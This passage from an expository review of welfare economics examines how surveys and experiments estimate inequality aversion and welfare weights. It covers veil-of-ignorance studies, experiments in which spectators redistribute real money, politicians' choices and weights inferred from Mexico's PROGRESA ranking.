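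Layard and Oparina argue more broadly that direct questions, which state the gain to each person, give low values of inequality aversion, while indirect ones, such as lotteries and comparisons of whole societies, give high values. Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, used both kinds in a survey of about 2,000 people in England. The direct version asked how far people agreed that reducing inequality matters more than improving the total. The indirect version asked them to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild. One such choice was between a society with incomes from £20,000 to £100,000 and an average of £60,000, and one with incomes from £30,000 to £70,000 and an average of £50,000.

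The grandchild questions again showed more aversion, but the method of calculation exaggerates the difference. The parameter here is an elasticity, not α, and a value of 1 means that cutting inequality by 1% is worth as much as raising income by 1%. Costa-Font and Cowell rescaled the direct answers to lie between 0 and 1 but let the indirect estimates range from −10 to 10. Someone indifferent between the two societies above has an elasticity of 0.36, so a single choice shows only whether a person's elasticity is above or below that value. Costa-Font and Cowell gave everyone who chose the more equal society an estimate of 5.18, halfway between 0.36 and 10.

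The answers can still reflect people's views on policy. In Finland, people who favoured the transfer or the more equal wages were also more likely to support progressive taxes and higher benefits, even after Pirttilä and Uusitalo accounted for their position on a left–right scale. Right-wing respondents were less favourable to both. Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between politics and aversion to inequality in life satisfaction. They suggest that people's answers may depend less on their usual economic loyalties when the question is about life satisfaction instead of money.

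### Health

Estimates of α for health are often much higher than those for income. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that Dolan and Tsuchiya estimated it at 29. If a poor group can expect 60 years of healthy life and a rich group 72, an α of 29 means that a small gain to the poor group is worth about 200 times the same gain to the rich group.

Respondents in such surveys compare groups that differ in income as well as health, so they may be trying to compensate the worse-off group for being poor. Schokkaert and Tarroux find estimates of inequality aversion between 1 and 10 in surveys that describe differences in health alone.

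People may also favour equality before they have thought about what must be given up for it. Two English studies, by Robson and others in 2017 and Cookson and others in 2018, tested this. Some respondents saw what their first answers implied, and others watched a video in which characters argued about the trade-off between total health and its distribution. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that respondents became less averse to inequality, with an α of around 10, which in the example above means weighting the poor group's gains about six times as heavily. According to Costa-Font and Cowell, respondents still valued a gain to the poorest fifth of the population at 2.6 times a gain to the richest fifth after one exercise, and at 7 times after the other. The 2017 study's sample was small, at 244 people.

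Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, separated concern for the sick from concern for the poor. Each of their 337 UK participants divided a budget among three imaginary people, some of whom gained more health than others from the same amount of money. The screen showed total health and the gap between the healthiest and the least healthy. Participants saw only the imaginary people's initials in the first rounds, and also saw their incomes in later rounds.

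No participant simply maximised total health, and more than three quarters gave more money to people who benefited less from it. The median participant's α was 3.2, but a single model fitted to all the choices gave 1.4. Once the model allowed for concern about health itself, the extra priority for the poor was weak, and slightly under a quarter of participants favoured the rich. Telling participants that low income had caused the bad health made no difference on average. So concern for the poor probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 3 and 29. Robson and colleagues also changed the task by letting participants adjust an allocation while watching the total fall, which may matter as much as whether participants see incomes.

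Costa-Font and Cowell found that people were, if anything, more averse to inequality in income than in health (their abstract states the reverse). Their measure, unlike α, accounts for the fact that healthy lifespans vary much less than incomes. Comparing α values from different domains is therefore misleading.

### What a single α is good for

The weights are easier to compare than the values of α. With an α of 3.2 over health, a gain to the group with 60 healthy years is worth 1.8 times the same gain to the group with 72. With an α of 0.48 over life satisfaction, a gain to someone at 3 is worth 1.7 times the same gain to someone at 9. The worse-off get about the same priority in both examples, although the first α is nearly seven times the second.

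The weights also depend less than α does on where the scale begins. Cooper and colleagues cite a study by Peasgood and others in which participants rated death at about 2 on the life-satisfaction scale. If a life at 2 has zero utility, subtracting 2 from every level changes Layard and Oparina's α from about 0.48 to about 0.27, but the respondents' answers don't change, so the weights for each step don't either.

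An estimate of α is most useful for decisions that resemble the survey question it came from. Layard and Oparina's 0.48 can guide a department choosing whom to help from a fixed budget. It is less useful for judging a reform that would make some people worse off, because the respondents never considered one. It also can't be applied directly to tax rates, because an α over incomes mixes views about fairness with views about what money does for people. Pirttilä and Uusitalo likewise think that a universal measure is unlikely and that society probably needs different values in different situations.

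For a particular decision, an analyst can calculate the α at which the ranking of policies changes and check which surveys give estimates above or below it. In Layard and Oparina's example, the ranking changes at 0.29, and both their direct survey question and Cooper and colleagues' gambles support helping the 1,000 people at 2 over the 1,500 at 8. If the other policy helped 5,000 people at 8, the ranking would change at 1.16. The direct question would then support helping the 5,000, while the gambles would support helping the 1,000, and the analyst would have to decide which question is more like the decision being made.

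## Experiments that vary the judge's own position

Cooper and colleagues' participants judged from behind a veil of ignorance, since the gambles would have affected them personally. Layard and Oparina's respondents were spectators who only decided whom else to help. A third kind of judge is the stakeholder, who knows which place in the distribution is theirs.

Schokkaert and Tarroux model a judge who values their own payoff and also, to some degree, social welfare. Writing β for the weight on social welfare and W for the judge's welfare function, the judge maximises

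$$v = u(\text{own payoff}) + \beta\, W(\text{everybody's payoffs})$$

If the payoffs are (9, 1), the score depends on the judge's position as follows:

| Judge's position | Score of (9, 1) |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder who gets the 9 | u(9) + βW(9, 1) |
| Stakeholder who gets the 1 | u(1) + βW(9, 1) |
| Behind the veil, with equal chances | ½u(9) + ½u(1) + βW(9, 1) |
| Spectator with a fixed fee | u(fee) + βW(9, 1) |
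| Same gamble, with nobody else involved | ½u(9) + ½u(1) |

A spectator gets the same fee whichever outcome they choose, so the first term cancels and only W affects the choice. The veil stops the judge from favouring a particular person, but the judge's own payoff still affects the choice. Suppose β is zero, so the judge cares about nobody else, and u is the square root of the payoff. Behind the veil, (9, 1) and (4, 4) both give an expected utility of 2, so this judge makes the same choices as a judge with an inequality aversion of 0.5.

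The risk task in the last row is a way to check for this. The judge faces the same gamble without a second person, so the welfare term disappears. If the judge chooses more equal amounts behind the veil than in the risk task, then in the model, W accounts for the difference.

### Judges who know their place

In *Envy, malice and Pareto efficiency*, Beckman, Zheng and colleagues (2002) had groups of five vote on Pareto improvements. When participants voted behind the veil, not knowing their own places, opposition averaged 10% across four countries, from 5.4% in Taiwan to 20% in Russia. When they knew their places, opposition ranged from 6.8% in the United States to 28% in China, and it reached 60% in some cases.

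None of these improvements would have cost the voters any money, so greed can't explain the opposition. Beckman and colleagues attribute it to envy and malice. A stakeholder's answer can therefore include feelings about other people's gains that the simple formula leaves out. Nationality also mattered a good deal. Even behind the veil, Russians opposed more improvements than Americans who knew their places.

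Outside the laboratory, many people misjudge their rank in the income distribution. Cruces and others surveyed 1,060 people in Buenos Aires and told a random group of them their true rank. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, people who had overestimated their rank wanted more redistribution after learning that they ranked lower than they thought. Self-interest is the natural explanation, but the same information could also change a spectator's mind, because people who know their own income also learn that others earn more than they believed.

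People who think social mobility is high are less supportive of redistribution. Americans tend to overestimate mobility, while Europeans tend to overestimate the risk of staying poor. Respondents to an ordinary survey about redistribution therefore have a stake in the outcome but are often wrong about their own present and future positions.

### Ethics or fear of risk?

The veil is supposed to remove this kind of bias, but its two best-known advocates disagreed about what people would choose behind it. Harsanyi gave the judge an equal chance of every position and argued that a rational judge would maximise expected utility, and so choose as a utilitarian would. Rawls also hid the probabilities, and argued for maximin. Utilitarians objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose maximin. Nearly all experiments tell participants the probabilities, so they are closer to Harsanyi's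 version.

Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, tested the utilitarian objection with 167 students at the University of Mannheim. One person, the giver, starts with 12 units worth a euro each, and the other starts with nothing. Each unit the giver gives up adds only half a unit to the other person's payoff. Giving up nothing leaves (12, 0), and giving up 8 units leaves (4, 4). Some students chose the transfer knowing that they were the giver. Others chose it before learning their role. Everybody also did the risk task, in which nobody filled the other role. The working paper, Hörisch (2008), gives the average transfers:

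| Task | Participants | Everybody | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be the giver | 36 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Risk only | 167 | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |
| Behind the veil | 131 | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |

Students gave up more than twice as much behind the veil as when they knew they were the giver. But they gave up nearly as much when nobody else was involved, so fear of risk could account for most of the increase. (The known position was always the richer one, so the experiment doesn't show how a stakeholder at the bottom would choose.)

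We can also express these amounts as inequality aversion (α). Someone with square-root utility and no concern for others would give up 4 units in both the veil task and the risk task. Someone who gave up the average of 3.48 units behind the veil would appear to have an α of 0.44. The average in the risk task corresponds to an α of 0.39, although that task involves no ethical judgment.

The remaining gap is statistically significant among the 131 participants who did both tasks (p = 0.04), but not when Hörisch compares all the participants in the two tasks (p = 0.20). Among the 131, it comes from the women, 60% of whom gave up more behind the veil than in the risk task, compared with 24% of the men. Maximin was unpopular, and only 18 of the 131 chose (4, 4) behind the veil. But 14 of them had not fully insured themselves in the risk task, so extreme fear of risk can't explain their choice,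 which answers the utilitarian objection.

Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, concluded that risk aversion is enough to explain choices behind the veil. Their 192 students in Alicante each made 24 choices in one of the three conditions. The fitted model scores each option as its average payoff minus a coefficient times the standard deviation of its payoffs. The coefficient was 0.35 behind the veil and 0.32 in the risk task, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the running example, (9, 1) has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, so it scores 3.6 with the first coefficient and 3.7 with the second, while (4, 4) scores 4 with either.

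Averages like these can hide opposing ethical views. In *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2022) therefore had 92 students at Xiamen University each make 40 pairs of choices. In each pair, the student divided the same sum twice, once between a rich and a poor position behind the veil and once between a good and a bad outcome of a private gamble. On average, students gave 30.3 to the poor position and 30.4 to the bad outcome. But 24 students reliably gave more to the poor position than to their own bad outcome, and 17 reliably gave less. The other 51 showed no reliable difference.

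The number 51 probably overstates how many people treated the tasks alike, because it includes students whose answers were too noisy to classify. When Heufer and colleagues instead compared the shape of each student's preferences in the two tasks, the preferences were indistinguishable for only 17% of students. By this method, 33% favoured equality, 28% favoured total wealth, and the rest fitted no category. The published version, Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2025), reports that these types are independent of risk preferences, so a researcher can't guess from somebody's caution with money whether they favour equality for others.

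Choosing the same way in both tasks doesn't show that someone is an egoist, although Heufer and colleagues use that label. Take a utilitarian who assumes that everybody gets the same utility from money as they do. For this judge, W(9, 1) is the average of u(9) and u(1), so the score behind the veil is (1 + β) times the score in the risk task. The judge therefore chooses the same way in both tasks however much they care about others, so even Harsanyi's ideal judge would count as an egoist.

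Confusing risk aversion with inequality aversion also leads to mistakes in policy analysis. Suppose an analyst takes the α of 0.5 from a judge behind the veil who has square-root utility and no ethical views. If the analyst then converts incomes into utilities by taking square roots and applies an α of 0.5 to those utilities, the analyst adds fourth roots of incomes and so counts the judge's risk aversion twice.

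### Spectators against judges behind the veil

If the veil reliably revealed people's ethical views, spectators should give the same answers as people behind it. Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009), in *To be or not to be involved*, reused the Alfaland questions with five regions instead of five people. Some students judged as outside observers, while others imagined that they had an equal chance of living in each region. The observers followed the transfer principle more often, although students in Israel didn't fit this pattern.

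Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004) found a similar difference when students compared two firms, each about to hire 100 graduates into jobs at three levels of pay. Only 10% to 13% of the students satisfied the axioms of expected utility theory. Harsanyi's argument from the veil of ignorance to utilitarianism depends on those axioms, so it doesn't describe how most of these students reasoned.

In health care, the difference can go the other way. Healthcare Economist's *Inequality aversion and option value* summarises a 2025 study by Hansen, Kjær and Gyrd-Hansen in which people behind the veil supported equality more than people deciding for patient groups they didn't belong to. The researchers think this is because people behind the veil value knowing that treatment will be available if they need it. Traub and colleagues' experiment had mixed results. Students behind the veil followed the transfer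 principle slightly less often than the social planners, but they ranked complete equality third among the seven lists with the same average income, two places higher than the planners did.

Under this formula, a judge can favor either more or less equality behind the veil than as a spectator. Suppose a judge is neutral about risk, so u equals the payoff, and W is the geometric mean. As a spectator, this judge prefers (4, 4), which scores 4, to (9, 1), which scores 3. Behind the veil with β = 0.5, the judge prefers (9, 1), which scores 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, to (4, 4), which scores 4 + 2 = 6. A utilitarian who greatly fears risk can move the opposite way, so no fixed correction will turn veil answers into spectator answers. Perhaps people fear going without medical treatment more than they fear a low income in an imaginary country, but these studies differ in too many respects to establish that.

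### Choosing principles instead of payoffs

Some researchers ask people behind the veil to choose a general rule. In experiments that Frohlich, Oppenheimer and others published in 1987, groups discussed four principles and tried to agree on one. They could maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed floor, or the average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that every group reached agreement and that 25 of 27 chose to maximise the average with a floor.

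No power mean can reproduce the choices of a group that maximizes the average subject to a floor. With a floor of 2, the group picks (7, 2) over (4, 4), because both outcomes respect the floor and the first has the higher average. That requires p to be above about 0.34. The same group picks (4, 4) over (100, 1.9), because 1.9 is below the floor, and that requires p to be about −0.9 or lower. The groups' choice also doesn't separate ethics from fear any better than individual choices do, since a cautious person would want a floor as insurance.

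Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the same idea to AI. In five online studies, 2,508 people played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four with an AI assistant. Some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the best fields.

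In four of the studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high among participants who didn't know their field as among those who did. The fifth study showed participants only bar charts, with the options labeled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant difference. The wording of a principle may therefore influence people's choices as much as its effects do.

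The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In a study of 890 people, they looked at those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose the assistant's help if they chose that principle again. Of these, 66% kept the principle if they had first chosen it behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their field. Weidinger and colleagues see this as evidence that people endorse veil choices on reflection. The comparison somewhat favors the veil, because some people who had known their field had presumably picked the principle only because it helped them. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping the principle.

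Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness explains choices behind the veil better than risk does. In their first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices, while their answers to a questionnaire about risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and somebody who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair whatever their reason. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field they would get, they "might as well make it more fair for everyone", which could express either a concern for fairness or a wish to avoid risk.

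The fourth study is closer to a risk task because the researchers told participants that the other players were computer programs. Participants behind the veil still favoured the worst-off more than participants who knew their field. Since there was nobody to be fair to, insurance against being worst-off seems a better explanation, although many participants still wrote about fairness. The game offered only two principles, so the choices can't show how much total harvest people would give up for the worst-off. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers wanted the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in other parts of the world.

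### Matching the position to the purpose

Spectators are the best judges for estimating the welfare function itself, because their attitude to risk in their own payoffs doesn't affect their judgments. But they lose nothing by answering carelessly. Hörisch points out that a spectator can impose a very unequal outcome without being affected by it, whereas a judge behind the veil of ignorance may end up in the worst position.

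The veil suits rules that people will live under without knowing how they will fare, such as health insurance or unemployment benefits. These policies are partly meant to protect people against bad luck, so a judge's aversion to risk is relevant. However, Schokkaert and Tarroux note that Amartya Sen and others doubt that choices behind the veil should settle what is just. A researcher who estimates α from these choices should at least give the same people a risk task with the same sums, as Heufer and colleagues did.

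Stakeholders are poor judges of the whole distribution, but they vote, so a government that wants to know whether a reform will survive has to ask them. They also know what losing part of their income or missing a treatment would mean to them, which a spectator can only guess. An analyst can use stakeholders' knowledge to estimate the utility vector and leave the choice of welfare function to spectators.

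## Experiments in which people decide for others

Researchers can give spectators a reason to answer carefully by carrying out some of their decisions, so that real people gain or lose money.

In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) asked almost 4,000 Americans, whom they call social architects, to redistribute money between other people. Each architect made decisions for six pairs of people with different after-tax incomes. In most versions, one person in every pair earned $70,000 a year, and the other earned between $8,000 and $500,000. Both started with $1,500 from the researchers. The architect chose either to move $500 from the richer person to the poorer one or to make a larger transfer, in which the amount taken could differ from the amount given. The researchers picked one architect at random and carried out one of that person's choices.

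Four questions per pair locate the architect's point of indifference. Suppose an architect finds moving $500 from the richer person to the poorer one exactly as good as taking $1,087.50 from the richer person and giving the poorer one $912.50. The larger transfer gives the poorer person an extra $412.50 and costs the richer person an extra $587.50. The architect therefore values a dollar to the richer person as much as about 70 cents to the poorer one, so the ratio of the richer person's welfare weight to the poorer person's is 412.50/587.50, or about 0.70.

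Because all six pairs share one person, the ratios put all seven people on a single scale. Capozza and Srinivasan then fit weights proportional to $c^{-e}$, where c is after-tax income and e is inequality aversion over incomes. Across all versions of the experiment, e is 0.34. At that value, a dollar to somebody who earns twice as much is worth 79 cents. (The paper gives 66 cents, which would require an e of 0.6.)

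| Version of the experiment | e | Value of $1 to someone earning twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, described as taking from the richer person | 0.37 | 77¢ |
| First wave, described as payments to both people | 0.51 | 70¢ |
| First wave, described as taking, all compared with a person on $500,000 | 0.10 | 93¢ |
| First wave, described as payments, all compared with a person on $500,000 | 0.14 | 91¢ |
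| Second wave, real money | 0.53 | 69¢ |
| Second wave, hypothetical money | 0.76 | 59¢ |
| Second wave, income brackets instead of exact incomes | 0.07 | 95¢ |
| Second wave, income brackets, architect might receive money | 0.46 | 73¢ |

The two versions with the $500,000 person give low values partly because even the most progressive answers possible produce an e of only 0.57, compared with 2.25 when the common person earns $70,000. The value of 0.07 is more troubling because it comes from architects who were impartial and decided about real money, like those in the version that gave 0.53, but who saw income brackets instead of exact incomes. If that difference caused the drop, a small change in presentation removed nearly all of the measured aversion to inequality.

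### The public's weights and the government's

Since the architects saw incomes after taxes and transfers, an e above zero means they wanted more redistribution than the American system provides. Capozza and Srinivasan compare the public with the government using the median architect's e in the three versions with exact incomes, real money and a common income of $70,000. These medians range from 0.3 to 0.6. The weights that would make the existing income tax optimal have an e of about 0.10, and those implied by transfer programmes have an e of about 0.27. On this comparison, the public's weights are 3 to 6 times as progressive as those implied by the tax schedule and 1.1 to 2.2 times as progressive as those implied by transfers. The public's weights are still less progressive than the weights economists often assume, which have an e of 1.

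If the comparison had used the version with income brackets, the public's weights would have looked much like the tax schedule's. Another survey question still supports the direction of the result, since 67% of architects wanted more redistribution, and those with more progressive weights tended to want more of it. The multiples are less certain, which matters in practice because the public's weights, in a standard model of income taxation, imply marginal tax rates 13 to 25 percentage points higher on average than current ones.

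Capozza and Srinivasan consider whether politicians listen more to the rich. Giving extra influence to high earners, whose weights were less progressive, could account for 44% to 58% of the gap between the public's weights and those implied by the tax schedule. But they chose the amount of influence to close the gap, so the result shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't test it.

Individual architects disagreed a great deal. About 65% had weights that fell with income, and 35% had weights that rose. Republicans had less progressive weights than other architects, but even they favoured the poor on average. The split overstates the disagreement because the method has no category for equal weights. Somebody who values every dollar the same still has to pick an answer to the first question, and so counts as slightly progressive or slightly regressive.

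Some of the 35% may also have ignored the recipients' incomes. Moving $500 leaves the pair with $2,000 and $1,000 of the researchers' money, a gap of $1,000, while every alternative leaves a gap of $2,000. An architect who wants to split the researchers' money as evenly as possible will therefore reject every alternative, and the formula then implies that this architect values a dollar to the richer person 39 times as much as a dollar to the poorer one. Answers did cluster at 39. Capozza and Srinivasan suggest that some architects with regressive weights are libertarians who want to undo existing redistribution. But if others were splitting the researchers' money evenly, the public is more averse to income inequality than the estimates indicate.

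In 2025, Capozza and Srinivasan planned a new experiment with 2,000 people that should help settle this. Some participants must confirm each choice by picking between the final income distributions it would produce. All participants can repeat the task four weeks later, which will show whether their weights are stable. The registry entry listed no results as of its last update in August 2025.

### Why the causes of inequality matter

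The architects knew what the recipients earned but not how they earned it. A utilitarian architect might favour poorer people because a dollar does more for them, while one who cares about equal opportunity might favour them because more of them had a bad start in life, and both could assign the same weights. Capozza and Srinivasan count this as an advantage, because an analyst can evaluate a reform based on income without knowing which ideal the weights reflect. But the weights could change if the architects learned where the incomes came from.

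Schokkaert and Tarroux report that survey respondents attach overwhelming importance to the causes of income differences. People generally want to compensate others for bad luck but hold them responsible for their effort, though they disagree about what counts as luck and what counts as effort. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden found in 2020 that Norwegian and American spectators were less likely to equalise earnings when the difference came from productivity than when it came from luck. In a survey experiment by Begoña Cabeza and co-authors, people became more altruistic towards somebody who had worked hard and less altruistic towards somebody who had been lucky.

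Suppose a spectator chooses utilities of (5, 5) over (9, 1) when the first person got the 9 by luck, but chooses (9, 1) when that person worked for it. No function of the utilities alone can reproduce both choices, because it ranks the two options the same way in both cases.

The same problem arises with equal sacrifice, a principle that the economist Matthew Weinzierl has brought into the theory of taxation. It requires a tax to reduce everyone's utility by the same amount, so the final utilities alone can't show whether a tax was fair by this standard. If two people's utilities after tax are (9, 1), the tax was fair if they started at (10, 2) and unfair if they started at (9, 3).

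The source of a utility number can affect how people divide goods. In 1984 Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to divide fruit between two recipients. In one version, the recipients differed in how much vitamin their bodies could extract from the fruit, and in another, in how much they liked the taste. Many people were willing to make up for a difference in needs but not for the equivalent difference in tastes.

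A welfarist can reply that the utilities in such cases differ. Perhaps the person who worked for the 9 would resent losing it, and the lucky person wouldn't mind. Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin designed the experiments in *Preferences for Rights* (2024) to rule out this kind of reply. Their 1,800 spectators made decisions about goods for people on low incomes in Memphis, Tennessee.

In the first experiment, a lottery gave a good to one of two people, and the spectator had no information that distinguished them. Neither person knew the result. The spectator could pay to stop the researchers from running the lottery again. A welfarist should pay nothing, because a second lottery would give both people the same chances as the first, and nobody could feel the loss of a prize they didn't know they had won. But 46% of spectators paid when the good was a bus ticket or gym membership, and 53% paid when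 it was a lawyer or health care.

In the second experiment, a spectator could give a person cash or pay extra to let the person choose between the cash and a good. Among spectators who were at least 90% sure that the person would take the cash, 39% still paid to offer the choice when the good was an ordinary one, and 55% did when it was a lawyer or health care.

Of the spectators who judged lawyers or health care, 73% paid in at least one of the two experiments. This is a generous count of non-welfarists, because any positive payment qualifies and somebody who is 90% sure about the cash has a small welfarist reason to offer the alternative. Some spectators may also have misunderstood the lottery. Caspi and colleagues therefore put more weight on the difference between goods, since confusion should affect both kinds of goods equally. In the lottery experiment that difference is only about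 8 percentage points, far below 73% but enough to reject the view that everybody is a welfarist.

In another experiment with 6,000 people, spectators paid more to preserve the lottery result when the lawyer would make more of a difference. Caspi and colleagues conclude that non-welfarist concerns grow with the stakes. But a spectator who mistook the question for one about a lawyer's value would also pay more for a better lawyer.

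The type of good also affects estimates of inequality aversion. When spectators provided for ten people with different incomes, they were 64% more likely to treat all ten alike if they were providing lawyers or health care than if they were providing cash or ordinary goods. A researcher who used only decisions about lawyers would therefore infer that spectators give less priority to the poor than would a researcher who used decisions about cash.

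### Weights that depend on history

Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed in 2016 to keep welfare weights but let them depend on more than utility. In the version that Capozza and Srinivasan use, person j's weight is

$$g_j = g(c_j, \theta_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the person's consumption and $\theta_j$ contains anything else the judge considers relevant, such as parental income or whether the person earned the money. A small reform that changes each person's consumption by $r_j$ is an improvement if $\sum_j g_j r_j$ is positive. The spectator who cares about luck might give the person at 1 a weight of 1, and give the person at 9 a weight of 0.3 if they were lucky and 1.2 if they worked. Moving a dollar from the richer person to the poorer one is then good in the first case and bad in the second.

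These weights can represent the spectator's choices, but they no longer come from a single function of utilities. Because they evaluate small changes from the current situation, an analyst comparing two very different societies has to add up many such changes, and different routes between the two can give different answers. The economist Itai Sher argued in 2024 that generalised weights can rank tax policies inconsistently for this kind of reason.

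Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell raised a broader objection in 2001. Suppose a rule ranks an earned (9, 1) above a lucky (9, 1). If we add a tiny amount to everybody's utility in the lucky outcome, everyone is better off there than in the earned one. But the rule still ranks the earned outcome higher, unless any gain in utility, however small, outweighs whether the outcome was earned. Somebody who cares about desert may accept ranking an outcome higher when it is worse for everyone, but many people who reject welfarism would probably find it uncomfortable.

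As a compromise, Caspi and colleagues suggest that if people care about rights for their own sake, that concern is part of their utility, so a welfarist has to count it. This makes the choices compatible with welfarism, but it changes what the social welfare function measures. A poor defendant's right to a lawyer matters partly because it satisfies onlookers, and a right that few onlookers care about counts for less. A researcher who wants to know what spectators think is good for the recipients still has to separate that judgment from the spectators' own concern for rights.

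### Judges who see only rankings

Spectators often have even less information than a utility vector would give them. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) told them only how five people ranked the options. The student spectators assigned work tasks to the five people or chose which Swiss political party would receive a donation on the group's behalf. They knew that any of their decisions might affect a real group.

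Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. Majority rule picks A, although two people rank it last. A scoring rule gives an option 1 point for each first place, s points for each second place and nothing for last place. A scores 3 and B scores 2 + 3s, so B wins if s is above 1/3. With s = 0, only first places count, as in an ordinary election. With s = 1/2, this is the rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With s = 1, the winner is the option with the fewest last places.

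Identifying a participant's rule is harder than this example suggests. Five people can rank three options in 42 essentially different ways, so there are about $10^{20}$ rules that treat all people and all options alike and always pick a single winner. Ambuehl and Bernheim therefore listed plausible rules from the literature and assigned each participant to the one that best matched their choices. To check for missing rules, they also grouped participants by their choices alone. They found only one other rule that more than 2% of participants used, and it was almost the same as a rule on the list.

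Few participants followed majority rule. The great majority fitted a scoring rule, and more than 60% fitted one that gives more weight to moving somebody from their last choice to their middle choice than from their middle choice to their first. The mix of rules differed slightly between the two domains, work tasks and political donations. The rule assigned to each participant also predicted choices that Ambuehl and Bernheim had not used to assign it, including choices in the other domain. Samples of the general public in the United States and Sweden, who allocated money to charities, gave results much like the students'.

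A high s resembles a p below 1, since both favour gains at the bottom. But a utilitarian could also have a high s, if they assumed that people like their second choice almost as much as their first. Participants seem to guess at the strength of preferences. When Ambuehl and Bernheim made an option unavailable but still showed where people ranked it, participants mostly kept their earlier choice between the others, but many changed it when the option was also removed from the rankings. In the example, removing C leaves three people who prefer A to B and two who prefer B to A, with nothing to suggest that the two care more.

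Participants based their choices partly on guesses about utility, but they also gave weight to the ranks themselves. In the 2024 revision, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes*, Ambuehl and Bernheim add the practical difficulty that rules which are hard to manipulate tend to produce outcomes people find unappealing.

### German politicians

Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023), in *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, gave a shorter version to members of Germany's federal and state parliaments. Of the 2,588 they invited, 423 replied. The politicians decided for five citizens which of three political foundations would receive €30. They saw the citizens' rankings but not the foundations' names. In the example with three people ranking A first and two ranking it last, about three quarters of the politicians chose B. When four of the five citizens ranked A first and all five ranked B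 second, a quarter still chose B.

The politicians also estimated how much citizens would pay to send the donation to each foundation. On average, they guessed about €17.85 for a first choice, €6.36 for a second and −€0.71 for a last. If these amounts measure utility, the second choice is 38% of the way from worst to best, so a utilitarian with the average beliefs would have an s of 0.38. Using each politician's own guesses, Ambuehl and colleagues calculate that utilitarians would have picked the majority's favourite 64% of the time and the compromise 30%. The politicians actually picked the majority's favourite 41% of the time and the compromise 56%.

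This is good evidence that the politicians were not adding up willingness to pay, but weaker evidence about how averse they were to inequality. When Ambuehl and colleagues fit an exponent to the estimated amounts, the equivalent of p is 0.74, with a standard error of 0.34, so they can't rule out a p of 1. The politicians also believed that citizens would pay almost nothing to prevent a donation to their last choice, so they may have been avoiding last choices as such, more than any real harm to the citizens.

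Politicians from centrist parties favoured compromise most, but this pattern was not statistically significant after adjusting for age, experience and other characteristics. In a parallel experiment, the general public's choices did not differ significantly from the politicians', even though the public expected politicians to compromise less than they did. Only 16% of the politicians took part, and weighting the sample by party, age and education can't correct for every way those who didn't take part might differ.

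In another task, the politicians decided which payment options to offer a citizen, who could take some money early only by accepting less in total. More than half removed the least patient option, even when all the payments were at least a month away. They thought citizens would have chosen the removed options about 22% of the time. The politicians therefore did not simply accept citizens' own preferences as the measure of what was good for them. A researcher who takes utilities from people's choices and fits a welfare function to verdicts like these may mistake a disagreement about what makes people better off for inequality aversion.

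## Welfare weights inferred from actual policies

Governments also reveal something about their priorities when they decide who gets a benefit first. Suppose a cash-transfer programme ranks poor households ahead of rich ones. If a transfer helps both equally, the ranking implies a higher welfare weight on the poor. If it helps the poor twice as much, equal weights can explain the ranking. If it helps the poor ten times as much, the programme's designers could value a gain to a rich household five times as highly as the same gain to a poor one and still put the poor first. Björkegren and colleagues use an example like this to introduce their method.

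### Fitting weights to a ranking

They write the value of giving household i the benefit as

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\left(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\right)$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the effect on outcome j, such as the household's consumption or its children's health, and $b_j$ is the value of that outcome. The constant a is the value of providing the benefit regardless of its effects. The welfare weight w depends on characteristics $x_i$, such as income.

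After estimating the effects, the researchers treat the policy's ranking of households as a list of inequalities. If household A ranks above household B, the value of treating A plus a random error must exceed the value of treating B plus its own error. An ordered logit turns these inequalities into probabilities, so the larger the difference in value, the more likely A is to rank above B. The fitted weights and outcome values are the ones that make the actual ranking most probable. The method also works, though less precisely, when a researcher knows only who was eligible.

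In their study of PROGRESA, Björkegren and colleagues use the exclusion restriction that a household's exact mix of ages and sexes, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, is assumed to affect how much the household benefits but not its welfare weight.

### What PROGRESA's ranking implies

PROGRESA began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, on condition that children attended school and the family saw a doctor regularly. Officials randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000. The researchers compared the two groups to see who gained most, then fitted the model to the ranking of 7,767 households that had both young and school-age children.

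The table compares the priority each characteristic had in the original score with the welfare weights implied by that score, a revised 2003 score, and a survey of Mexican residents.

| Characteristic | Priority, original score | Weight, original score | Weight, 2003 score | Weight, residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
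| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
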